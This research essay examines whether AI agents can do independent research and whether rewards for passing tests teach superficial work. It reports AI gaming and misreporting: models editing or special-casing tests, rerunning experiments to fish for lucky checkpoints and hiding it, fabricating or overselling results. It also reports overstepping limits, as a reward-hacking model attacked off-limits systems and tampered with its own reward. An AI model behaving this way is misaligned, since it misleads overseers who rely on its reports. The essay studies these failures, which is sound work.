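The logs contained no significant reward hacking. The agents tended to start with more exciting claims and abandon them when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. The papers were therefore fairly honest, though bad. We might have expected worse behavior from models trained heavily to pass tests, and most of the surveyed collaborators did expect the agents to cherry-pick results.

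### A second model, and the limits of two cases

To check whether Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw had been a poor choice, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. If the agent stopped early, the scaffold gave it a new review of its paper and resumed the run.

Nearly all the same problems appeared. The experiments were too small, the paper contributed nothing new, and the figures were badly formatted. The agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite direction. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It improved on the Opus 4.8 agent in one respect, by finding and using real data that had shifted naturally. The Opus agent had relied almost entirely on data with artificial shifts.

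More reasoning also helped. In two pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning, skimmed the literature and returned papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't ask the authors to review them. The team then had Claude Fable 5 study the logs and improve the scaffold, but this didn't help much, partly because Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single observation, one of the habits it was supposed to correct.

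The evidence comes from only two questions and five runs, including the pilots. The human reviewers also knew an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred way of answering the question. I don't think this can explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers had no competing paper to defend and found many of the same flaws. But the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, and nobody tested it on a good paper, so it may reject everything.

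Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They released the reviews and much of the underlying record so others can check their interpretation. Their collaborators disagree about what went wrong. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents reasoned badly or got locked into an early belief.

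The human authors had much more time and computing power than the agents. More of either probably wouldn't have saved these two papers, since the agents left much of their budget unused and the reviewers complained mostly about the choice of experiments. Better models might have produced better papers. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research, and several stronger models have come out since.

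### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

Most research work is neither a benchmark nor a six-day project on an open question. OpenAI has measured how often agents succeed at the tasks that its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026):

| Estimated time for a person | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
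| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers.

This doesn't fit the simple view that coding is easy for agents and research is hard. Serving code is engineering, while monitoring a run takes at least a little interpretation, because the agent has to look at results and decide whether something is wrong. If coding practice improved only coding, we would expect the opposite result.

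The gap could also have less interesting explanations. Monitoring tasks may be shorter. Training runs may also be healthy most of the time, in which case an agent that reports no problem will usually be right. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, often across many chips, and a small mistake can make it useless. We can't tell from the two percentages alone how much each of these matters.

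It also matters who decided what counted as success. In OpenAI's first method, described in its earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI agent examined the record of each task and classified the outcome where it could find evidence of what had happened. OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes and used the estimated time a person would need as a stand-in for difficulty. By that method, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

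OpenAI updated the method for the November figures, so we can't combine the two reports into one trend. If the new method still leaves out uncertain outcomes, the success rates probably provide little evidence about how well agents handle open research questions. A classifier can often detect whether a script worked, but it will have more trouble determining whether an agent was right about why one training run beat another.

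Both EconoTimes and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) point out that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could also explain the rise between March and October. If researchers stopped assigning the kinds of tasks they had seen agents fail at, the success rate would go up even if the model stayed the same. Changes in delegation could also have lowered the success rate, if researchers responded to better models by giving them harder work.

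*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which favours clear-cut work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task length projected from benchmark scores is 33 times what OpenAI's agents can handle internally. I would not put much weight on this number, because the benchmark figure is extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index and some of the internal tasks may have been vague or impossible. But benchmarks do seem to overstate what agents can do, which agrees with what happened when Kirgis and colleagues removed the score.

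According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep having better ideas than the agents.

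In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced. Researchers may prefer to keep those decisions, so this doesn't show that agents plan badly. The effect on troubleshooting is clearer. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Repairing a broken experiment is about as close to a SWE-bench task as research gets, so coding practice would most likely help there.

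### What a rejected paper says about training

The two rejected papers don't establish that coding practice failed to transfer to research, because they show how good the agents' judgement was and not how much practice had changed it. If coding practice had improved an agent's choices enough to raise its paper from a 1 to a 2 on the reviewers' scale, that would be transfer to experimental judgement, but the reviewers would still have rejected the paper.

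Without the coding practice, the same model would probably have struggled to run the experiments at all, like the agents in EXP-Bench, leaving little judgement to assess. Better engineering makes bad judgement easier to see because the agent gets far enough to make mistakes such as giving up on a good hypothesis after five hours.

We also cannot measure the change by comparing EXP-Bench with the shadow evaluations. The EXP-Bench design scores measure agreement with a published plan, while the shadow evaluations test whether an expert would accept the paper. The models also differ in much more than how much they were trained on coding.

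One result is weak evidence of what a model has learned, as Opus 4.8 shows. On TasteVal, where it had a clear score to improve, it came close to the best human experts at choosing experiments. With the same training, it chose badly on the two open questions. The model evidently had some useful judgement, from coding practice or elsewhere, but it didn't apply it well when it had no measure of how far it was from an answer. It may have had too little practice on projects that last for days, or at deciding to abandon one. Either could explain the failure even if coding practice had helped.

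The shadow evaluations count against the strong claim that coding practice on the scale developers now use is enough to produce a competent independent researcher. If it were, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol should have done much better. Some skill may have transferred from coding, but not enough for these questions.

Someone could test whether coding practice improves research by running a shadow evaluation on two copies of a model that differ only in that practice, with a third program writing the code for both. Both copies would probably fail to gain acceptance, so the comparison would need finer measures from the logs, such as how long an agent pursues a hypothesis before dropping it and whether its experiments were large enough to detect the effect it was looking for. Telling a small difference from luck would still require many research questions, and each would need an expert willing to do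 a review that takes days.

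## Why a reward for passing tests might teach superficial work

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied wrote bad papers, but without significant reward hacking. Coding practice could still harm research if it teaches models to do superficial work, which meets the visible criteria for being done but lacks the checks that would make it trustworthy. For example, a bug fix might pass its tests but break an untested feature, or a comparison of two learning-rate schedules might use only one seed for each.

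The argument that pass rewards cause this has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on whether the final output passes.
2. Passing can take less work than doing the job carefully.
3. Training strengthens general habits as well as the moves that solve a particular task.
4. Those habits carry over to experiments.

If any of these is false, rewarding a model for passing tests may still be a poor way to train a researcher, but it wouldn't be the cause of the bad habits.

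### How a careless pass earns as much as a careful one

A popular way to compare a model's attempts at the same task during reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *R³L* (2026) and *Dr. MAS* (2026), two papers that build on it, give the same formula for an attempt's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are of the rewards for all attempts at that task. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

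Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix a bug. In one, it traces the bug to its cause and checks the code that depends on the fix. In the other three, it patches only the symptom, and two of those patches pass the tests. The careful fix and the two passing patches each get a reward of 1, and the failed patch gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
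| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, passes | 1 | +0.58 |
| Careless, passes | 1 | +0.58 |
| Careless, passes | 1 | +0.58 |
| Careless, fails | 0 | −1.73 |

The careless passes get the same advantage as the careful one. The failure gets a negative advantage three times as large, so training strongly discourages carelessness whenever the tests catch it. Some developers, including Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Arctic-SWE*, skip the division by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +0.25 and −0.75, in the same proportion.

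If all four attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Attempts at the same task often all get the same result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on tasks from SWE-Gym, with eight attempts per group. On the original tasks, only 2,365 of 3,840 groups contained both passes and failures. Once a model can reliably pass a task without being careful, a reward for passing won't teach it to be careful on that task.

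### When care pays for itself

Training favours care only if care raises the pass rate by more than it costs:

pass rate with care − pass rate without care > cost of care

Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, careful attempts pass 92% of the time, careless ones pass 90% of the time, and the extra effort of being careful is equivalent to losing 0.05 in reward (these figures are invented). A careful attempt is then worth 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87 on average, and a careless one is worth 0.90. Training therefore pushes the model towards carelessness, even though careful attempts pass more often.

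A reward based only on passing tests doesn't penalize effort, so any loss of reward from extra checking has to come from another part of the training setup. Some developers subtract a penalty for long answers. Others limit how long an attempt can last, and checking uses up part of the allowance. In Liu and colleagues' setup, for example, an attempt that reaches 100 turns without submitting earns nothing. A loss of 0.05 would mean that extra checking makes one attempt in twenty run out of turns. If there is no length penalty and plenty of time, the loss is close to zero and even a two-point advantage favours care.

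By the usual statistical standards, though, it would take about 3,200 attempts of each kind to reliably detect a two-point advantage. DeepSeek's training run included more than five million attempts, so a large run could be enough to detect such a small difference, provided the model sometimes works carefully.

Whether careful work raises the reward also depends on what the tests cover. If the model checks its work and fixes a bug that the tests would have caught, it passes instead of failing, but fixing a bug that no test covers doesn't change the reward.

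### What maintainers would reject

METR has twice compared test results with human judgement. In the first study, *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. It passed the tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 submissions and found none that a project could add to its code without further work.

Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. One of these still had a fault in its core functionality, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. That looks like superficial completion, since the next programmer would need those tests to trust the change. METR estimated that the passing submissions needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, compared with the average of 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original tasks.

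The second, larger study is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches. After adjusting for this, METR still found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

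Some of these patches broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, perhaps only because the model didn't know them. METR points out that a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch, while the agents had one attempt. It thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the problems.

Neither study compares models with and without a pass reward, but the later one covers several generations of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches with faults in core functionality. We would expect this if training had improved passing faster than correctness. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure, so Anthropic's changes didn't simply raise the pass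 rate by lowering quality.

Across all five models, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainer approval. But that difference is weakly significant, and it falls to 4.1 points when METR includes only models that led the field at release. The newest model in the study is more than a year old.

### How often tests reward a wrong fix

More recent studies measure how often a patch that passes the tests is wrong, rather than judging its style. Zhang and colleagues examined patches that their model wrote before training. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined attempts that developers had released as training data, which qualified for inclusion by passing the tests. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits successful attempts at five benchmarks.

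| Audit | Passing attempts examined | Judged wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | 1,854 | 26.1% |
| Rajan, SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Rajan, Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |
| *TestJack*, five benchmarks | 4,487 | 34.4% |

The figures differ partly because the models differ, but the rules for calling a patch wrong matter at least as much. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the *TestJack* audit refuted 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of another set as wrong. Rajan counts a patch as wrong only if it behaves differently from the reference fix on a stated requirement and several AI reviewers also call it wrong, so the true rate in that set is probably higher than 0.9%.

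AI models made most of these judgements. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, two authors checked 15 of the patches judged wrong, and one agreed on 10 and the other on 12. But the audit counted a patch as wrong only if running it showed that it had broken something that used to work, so it missed fixes that were merely incomplete. It left another 37.3% of the passing patches undetermined.

Many of the wrong fixes look like careless work. In Rajan's audit, one patch loads only 400 of a library's 589 components, and another drops two security checks from a login service. A few are closer to cheating, such as a patch that handles only the exact case in the test. All of them went into the training data, just as correct fixes would.

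Tests also reject correct fixes. Zhang and colleagues found at least one such test in 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks they audited, often because it required behaviour not described in the issue. A careful attempt at such a task can fail while a worse one passes because the model guessed the missing detail. With the rewards in the earlier example, the careful attempt would get −1.73. After they repaired or removed these tasks, training on the remaining tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two outside benchmarks than training on the original set.

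### Better graders and stronger models

These are mostly public collections, and developers have been improving their graders. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, describes an agent that looks for exploits in the training environments. Xiaomi tightened the environments and reran the agent until it found no more successful exploits in any of them. OpenAI noted in its July audit that flaws in evaluations are now easier to detect because models are more capable.

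The same progress makes models better at exploiting flaws in tests. Rajan asked Claude models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same instructions, succeeded on 57.8%. Both models saw part of the correct fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0%. A test suite that was adequate for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor.

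Repairs help, but they can introduce new errors. In Rajan's first repair runs, 61.9% of the AI-written tests rejected the correct fix. After engineers had spent 404 hours repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, which consists of command-line tasks, it found wrong solutions that passed on only 2 of 62.

If training on weak tests makes a model careless, training on stronger tests should make it more careful. Liu and colleagues report that strengthening the tests improved their agent's scores on tasks it hadn't trained on, even though it passed fewer of its training tasks. But these were single runs, so luck may account for some of the gain.

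Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three seeds and found no detectable change. They added 493 tests to 143 of their 512 training tasks, which caught about a quarter of the known incorrect solutions that had been passing. The model trained with the new tests did about as badly on them as the model trained without them, so it apparently hadn't learned to avoid the mistakes they catch. Rajan reports a difference of just 0.20 points on unseen problems in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment on short Python problems whose analysis plan was fixed in advance.

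This is some evidence against the view that weak tests do serious damage. But Zhang and colleagues went through the tasks only two and a half times in training, and three-quarters of the known wrong passes still earned a reward. The outside benchmarks also use tests, so a model that had become careless about things tests rarely check could score just as well on them.

### Hidden tests punish some carelessness

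In most software training, the model can't see the tests that will grade it. It doesn't know which mistakes the tests will catch, so doing the whole job properly should be the safest course. This is probably the best reason to doubt that passing the tests usually takes less effort than careful work.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) show in *ImpossibleBench* how much the visibility of tests matters for outright cheating. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task description and told the models to follow the description, so a model could pass only by cheating. With the tests visible, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected value, it passed only 2.9%.

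Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test cases, or changed how the program compared or stored values. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them restored that performance, but didn't prevent the other kinds of cheating.

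The benchmark shows what models do when honest work can't pass, a more extreme situation than when honest work is slow. The wording of the instructions had a large effect on cheating. On one set of puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report faulty tests. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, giving it the option to ask for human help reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. If cheating were a fixed habit, these changes should have reduced it less. GPT-5 may have cheated partly because it wrongly guessed that the user really wanted it to pass the tests.

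Hiding the tests stops a model from tailoring its work to them, but the model still loses no reward for a mistake that no test covers. The agent in METR's first study and the model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment couldn't see the tests, and both still produced work that passed them but had serious faults.

### Whether longer tasks reward checking

On a long task, a small early mistake can ruin everything built on it, so a model has more reason to check its work. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and checking lowers the chance of a fatal mistake at each step from 1% to 0.1%. Checking then raises the pass rate from about 82% to 98%. If passing earns a reward of 1 and checking subtracts 0.05 in total, checking raises the expected reward on this task, but the same deduction would outweigh the benefit on a one-step task. However, checking 20 steps usually takes longer than checking one. If the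 deduction grows with the number of steps, the extra length gives the model little additional reason to check.

The tests also have to cover how the parts work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see the tests of individual features but not the tests that combined features. For a database, the visible tests checked each type of operation separately, while the hidden tests used several in the same query. The written description required the operations to work both separately and together.

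Every leading agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but often many fewer of the hidden ones. This gap grew with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among runs on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Giving agents more rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

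Zhao and colleagues call this difference reward hacking, but that term seems too broad. The difference was larger for weaker models, so some of the failures probably come from an inability to design a large program. But one agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of test inputs instead of a working compiler, which doesn't look like an honest mistake. The study tested finished agents and didn't train any. Still, it shows that if the rewarded tests covered each feature separately, an agent could earn nearly the full reward on these tasks for a program whose parts didn't work together.

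Developers can also reward checking by making it the task. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests for reported bugs and succeeds if its test fails on the broken code and passes on the fixed code. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate by 22.6 points, to 62.2%. The reward is still pass or fail, but the agent can't earn it without producing a useful check. By contrast, training Xie and colleagues' model to imitate bug fixes sometimes made it worse at writing such tests. The behavior required to pass seems to matter more than whether the reward is pass or fail.

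### Whether shortcuts become habits

A model that finds a shortcut on one task may have learned only that shortcut. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target and write its answer in a program that comes with a test. It can solve the puzzle or tamper with the program so that the test passes. The reward depends only on the test, but the researchers can easily check whether the arithmetic is right.

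Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle. A faulty reward therefore doesn't always produce cheating, even when the model could easily get away with it.

Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that hadn't cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 successful attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every attempt that passed the test, as many developers do, and 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Several of the models now learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and in two of them the cheating rate peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, still hardly cheated. The cheating also spread from the puzzle to ordinary programming problems, where models copied expected answers from the visible tests.

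The imitation stage matters because developers often train on attempts that passed the tests. The 5,016 SWE-smith attempts in Xie and colleagues' comparison are one such collection. Of those Rajan could judge, 6.9% were wrong fixes, a larger share than the 1.2% in the puzzle experiment. But most of Rajan's examples look like mistakes rather than deliberate tampering, and nobody has shown that imitating another model's mistakes has the same effect.

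A model that learns to cheat on one set of coding tasks can also cheat on others it hasn't practised. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments with exploitable flaws, then tested them on ImpossibleBench. Earlier training meant to give some versions a stable character and good values didn't prevent the cheating.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates for finished models ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without worked examples. Reinforcement learning alone can't explain the difference, because Anthropic also uses a great deal of it to train its models.

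In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that looked for wider effects of reward hacking in the kind of environments developers use. Rajan cites it, along with two other works, for the finding that reward hacking learned in production coding environments spreads to broader misbehaviour.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments that they knew to be vulnerable, and the model learned to exploit them. In simulated security exercises, it then attacked off-limits systems to get the answers, which it had never done before this training. It also became willing to tamper with its own reward.

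However, this model misbehaved only where it could see a clear grader or a way to earn a high score, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was sabotaging research. It seems to have learned to do almost anything for a good grade, rather than to be careless in general.

The training was also much worse than normal, because Qi and colleagues chose environments for their flaws. They describe the result as what might have happened if Anthropic had not worked to prevent reward hacking. Comparing the model with its earlier version also doesn't show how much of the change came from the flaws and how much from additional reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a better control, in which one model trains on coding problems with exploitable tests and another on the same problems with the flaws fixed. It concludes that teaching a model beforehand to regard reward hacking as acceptable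 doesn't protect it from wider misbehaviour.

Even that control shows only the effect of rewarding cheating. It can't show whether pass rewards are harmful in themselves, because both models receive one. A model trained on sound tests might learn no bad habits, or it might learn to neglect whatever the tests leave out. Finding out would require training a third copy whose reward also depended on how carefully it worked. Some researchers have begun to try this kind of training.

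### Whether the habits reach experiments

The experiments on cheating can't easily be extended to research. Most of them measure deliberate exploits, while a careless researcher is more likely to leave something out, such as a control or a second seed. None of them tests whether a model rewarded for passing tests runs fewer checks when it moves from software to research. Results on related tasks are mixed. Bug-fixing practice sometimes made models worse at writing tests, but in Mehta and colleagues' coding study, the trained model designed a check that exposed a fault in its own program.

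The effect may also depend on the kind of research. A model that has learned to chase grades might do the same on a research task that is scored. An open research question has no such score, and the model that Qi and colleagues trained behaved well when it saw no grader. But a model may treat the person who will read its report as the grader. It could then aim for a confident report with tidy figures, just as it learned to aim for passing tests.

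Evidence that agents cut corners in experiments would not show that coding practice was the cause. An agent that runs one seed of each learning-rate schedule and declares a winner may have learned from rewards for passing tests to stop as soon as the work looks done. Or it may have learned this from reading thousands of papers that compare methods using a single seed.

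## Whether agents cut corners in experiments

If rewarding a model for passing tests teaches it to stop once its work looks finished, it should do the same in experiments. It might skip repeat runs, leave failed attempts out of its report, or claim more than its data support. Researchers have found AI agents doing all of these things. But these faults may have different causes, and training on coding benchmarks could explain some better than others. Hiding a run is dishonest, while skipping a control may only be poor statistics, and an agent that drops an idea after an hour may have misjudged how much time it had.

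### Two models try to match a human invention

InnovationEval, from Epoch AI, tests whether a model can discover a machine-learning method as good as one that people recently found. The human method in the first round was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each model had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one, run its own experiments and write up the outcome. Each had 3,000 GPU hours, 75 times what TasteVal allows, and no internet access.

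Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods that it had access to. It also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and counted only legitimate gains, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's research abilities may explain some of that failure, but they don't explain how the model wrote up its work.

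As the models struggled to make progress, they began repeating almost identical training runs. Results vary by chance, so one of the repeats will eventually look better. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

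Both models also oversold the methods in their write-ups. They described the mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work that they had drawn on in their reasoning. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and they can't tell how much of the behaviour was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence. The reruns are the best evidence of cheating, because both models identified the problem and went ahead anyway.

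The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but didn't disclose that its method came from existing work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Neither model matched the original result, and Fable 5 didn't match it either when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper.

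### Why the best of ten runs misleads

Suppose a new method is useless, so its results vary around the same average as the baseline's. A researcher runs it ten times and reports the best result. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of run-to-run variation.) More runs increase the lead, but slowly:

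| Runs of a useless method | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

In the learning-rate example, the three runs of the old schedule had a standard deviation of 0.02. If the researcher ran that schedule ten times, changing only the seed, the best run would have an error about 0.03 below the schedule's average. This is more than the 0.02 by which the new schedule seemed to be ahead.

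If she also runs the baseline only once, the useless method is even more likely to look better. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest, and ten of them use the useless method, so it beats the baseline ten times out of eleven.

Picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates the result further. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond fabrication* that the InnovationEval agents did this. If the noise is independent across four datasets, averaging a run's four scores halves it, so picking the run with the best average raises the result by only 0.77 standard deviations. Picking separately for each dataset raises each score by the full 1.54, and probably no single run achieved all of the reported scores.

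Keeping the best run isn't always wrong. A saved copy chosen this way, as Tulu 3's was, may really be a better model. But its score isn't evidence of a better method, since ten runs of the baseline would have produced a lucky copy too. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of runs and reports the averages. Disclosing that the result was the best of ten runs would at least let readers discount it.

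### What reviewers miss without the code

InnovationEval covers one problem and a handful of models. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger sample. They gave three coding agents short general guidelines and had them carry out whole projects, from the first idea to a finished paper. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running Kimi K2.5. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science. This set-up, called ResearchArena, produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

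An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's a flattering average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But the reviewer was poor at telling good papers from bad ones. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored the same accepted papers 1.52 points higher. Its lenient reviews also misled the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

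Zhang, Wang and colleagues then had all three agents review every paper with access to its code and logs. Average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points. Some of the fall may be due to the change of reviewers and instructions, so it doesn't measure the value of the code alone. Two of the human researchers also checked each paper against its files. These are the shares of papers with each problem:

| Agent | Paper doesn't match files | False references | Experiments too limited | Work departs from plan |
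| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

The first problem includes numbers that differ from the saved results, and components or settings that the paper describes but the code doesn't contain. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code occasionally fabricated results when its experiments failed. "Too limited" means, for example, that the agent used one small dataset, one model size or one random seed when the claim needed several.

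An agent can report its experiments honestly without doing them rigorously. Codex's papers almost always matched its files, but 41% rested on too little evidence. Codex openly described many of these as pilot studies, so readers wouldn't be misled, though they would learn little.

Kimi Code planned about 13 experiments per project, while Codex planned six, but it spent only 4.1 hours on the whole project, compared with 6.8 for Codex and 13.0 for Claude Code. It apparently planned more experiments than it could run and then wrote as though it had run them. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old baselines, which makes a method look better even if every number is accurate. They did this even when they discussed newer baselines elsewhere in the same paper.

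More computing power didn't improve the experiments. When Codex repeated its GPU projects on faster chips, its average score from the reviewers who could see the code fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top venue.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a more direct test of how much the extra records help auditors. Luo and colleagues (2026) assembled AI-run projects, some with hidden flaws in their methods. Audits of the paper alone were right 53.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% for audits that included records of the work. The set was balanced, so guessing would have been right about half the time. An agent whose only grader reads the finished paper could therefore hide most such flaws.

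### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

Other studies report high rates of wrong or invented results. Beel and colleagues (2025) examined seven papers by a system called the AI Scientist, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that four contained wrong or invented numbers. In MLR-Bench (2025), coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents write papers on 15 open problems, and an AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity.

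Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined that last result more closely by having people trace 256 numbers from 18 of the papers back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The official judge almost never found overt cheating, such as hard-coded results or leaked test data. Much of what looked like fabrication therefore seems to have been agents losing track of which number belonged to which run. The pass rate also depends on the judge. A second AI judge passed twice as many papers from a sample of 30.

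A misplaced number looks the same whether the agent confused two files or deliberately used the result of a better run. Honest errors should make the agent's claims look worse about as often as they make them look better, so counting the errors in each direction would be a simple way to look for bias.

These mistakes are also hard to catch by automatically checking whether a reported number appears anywhere in the agent's output. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this check accepts 87% to 95% of misplaced numbers.

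### When the instructions ask for a result

P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there's a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but it can still be well above 5%. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) takes its title from a well-known essay on how multiple comparisons can mislead researchers even when they aren't deliberately searching for a significant result.

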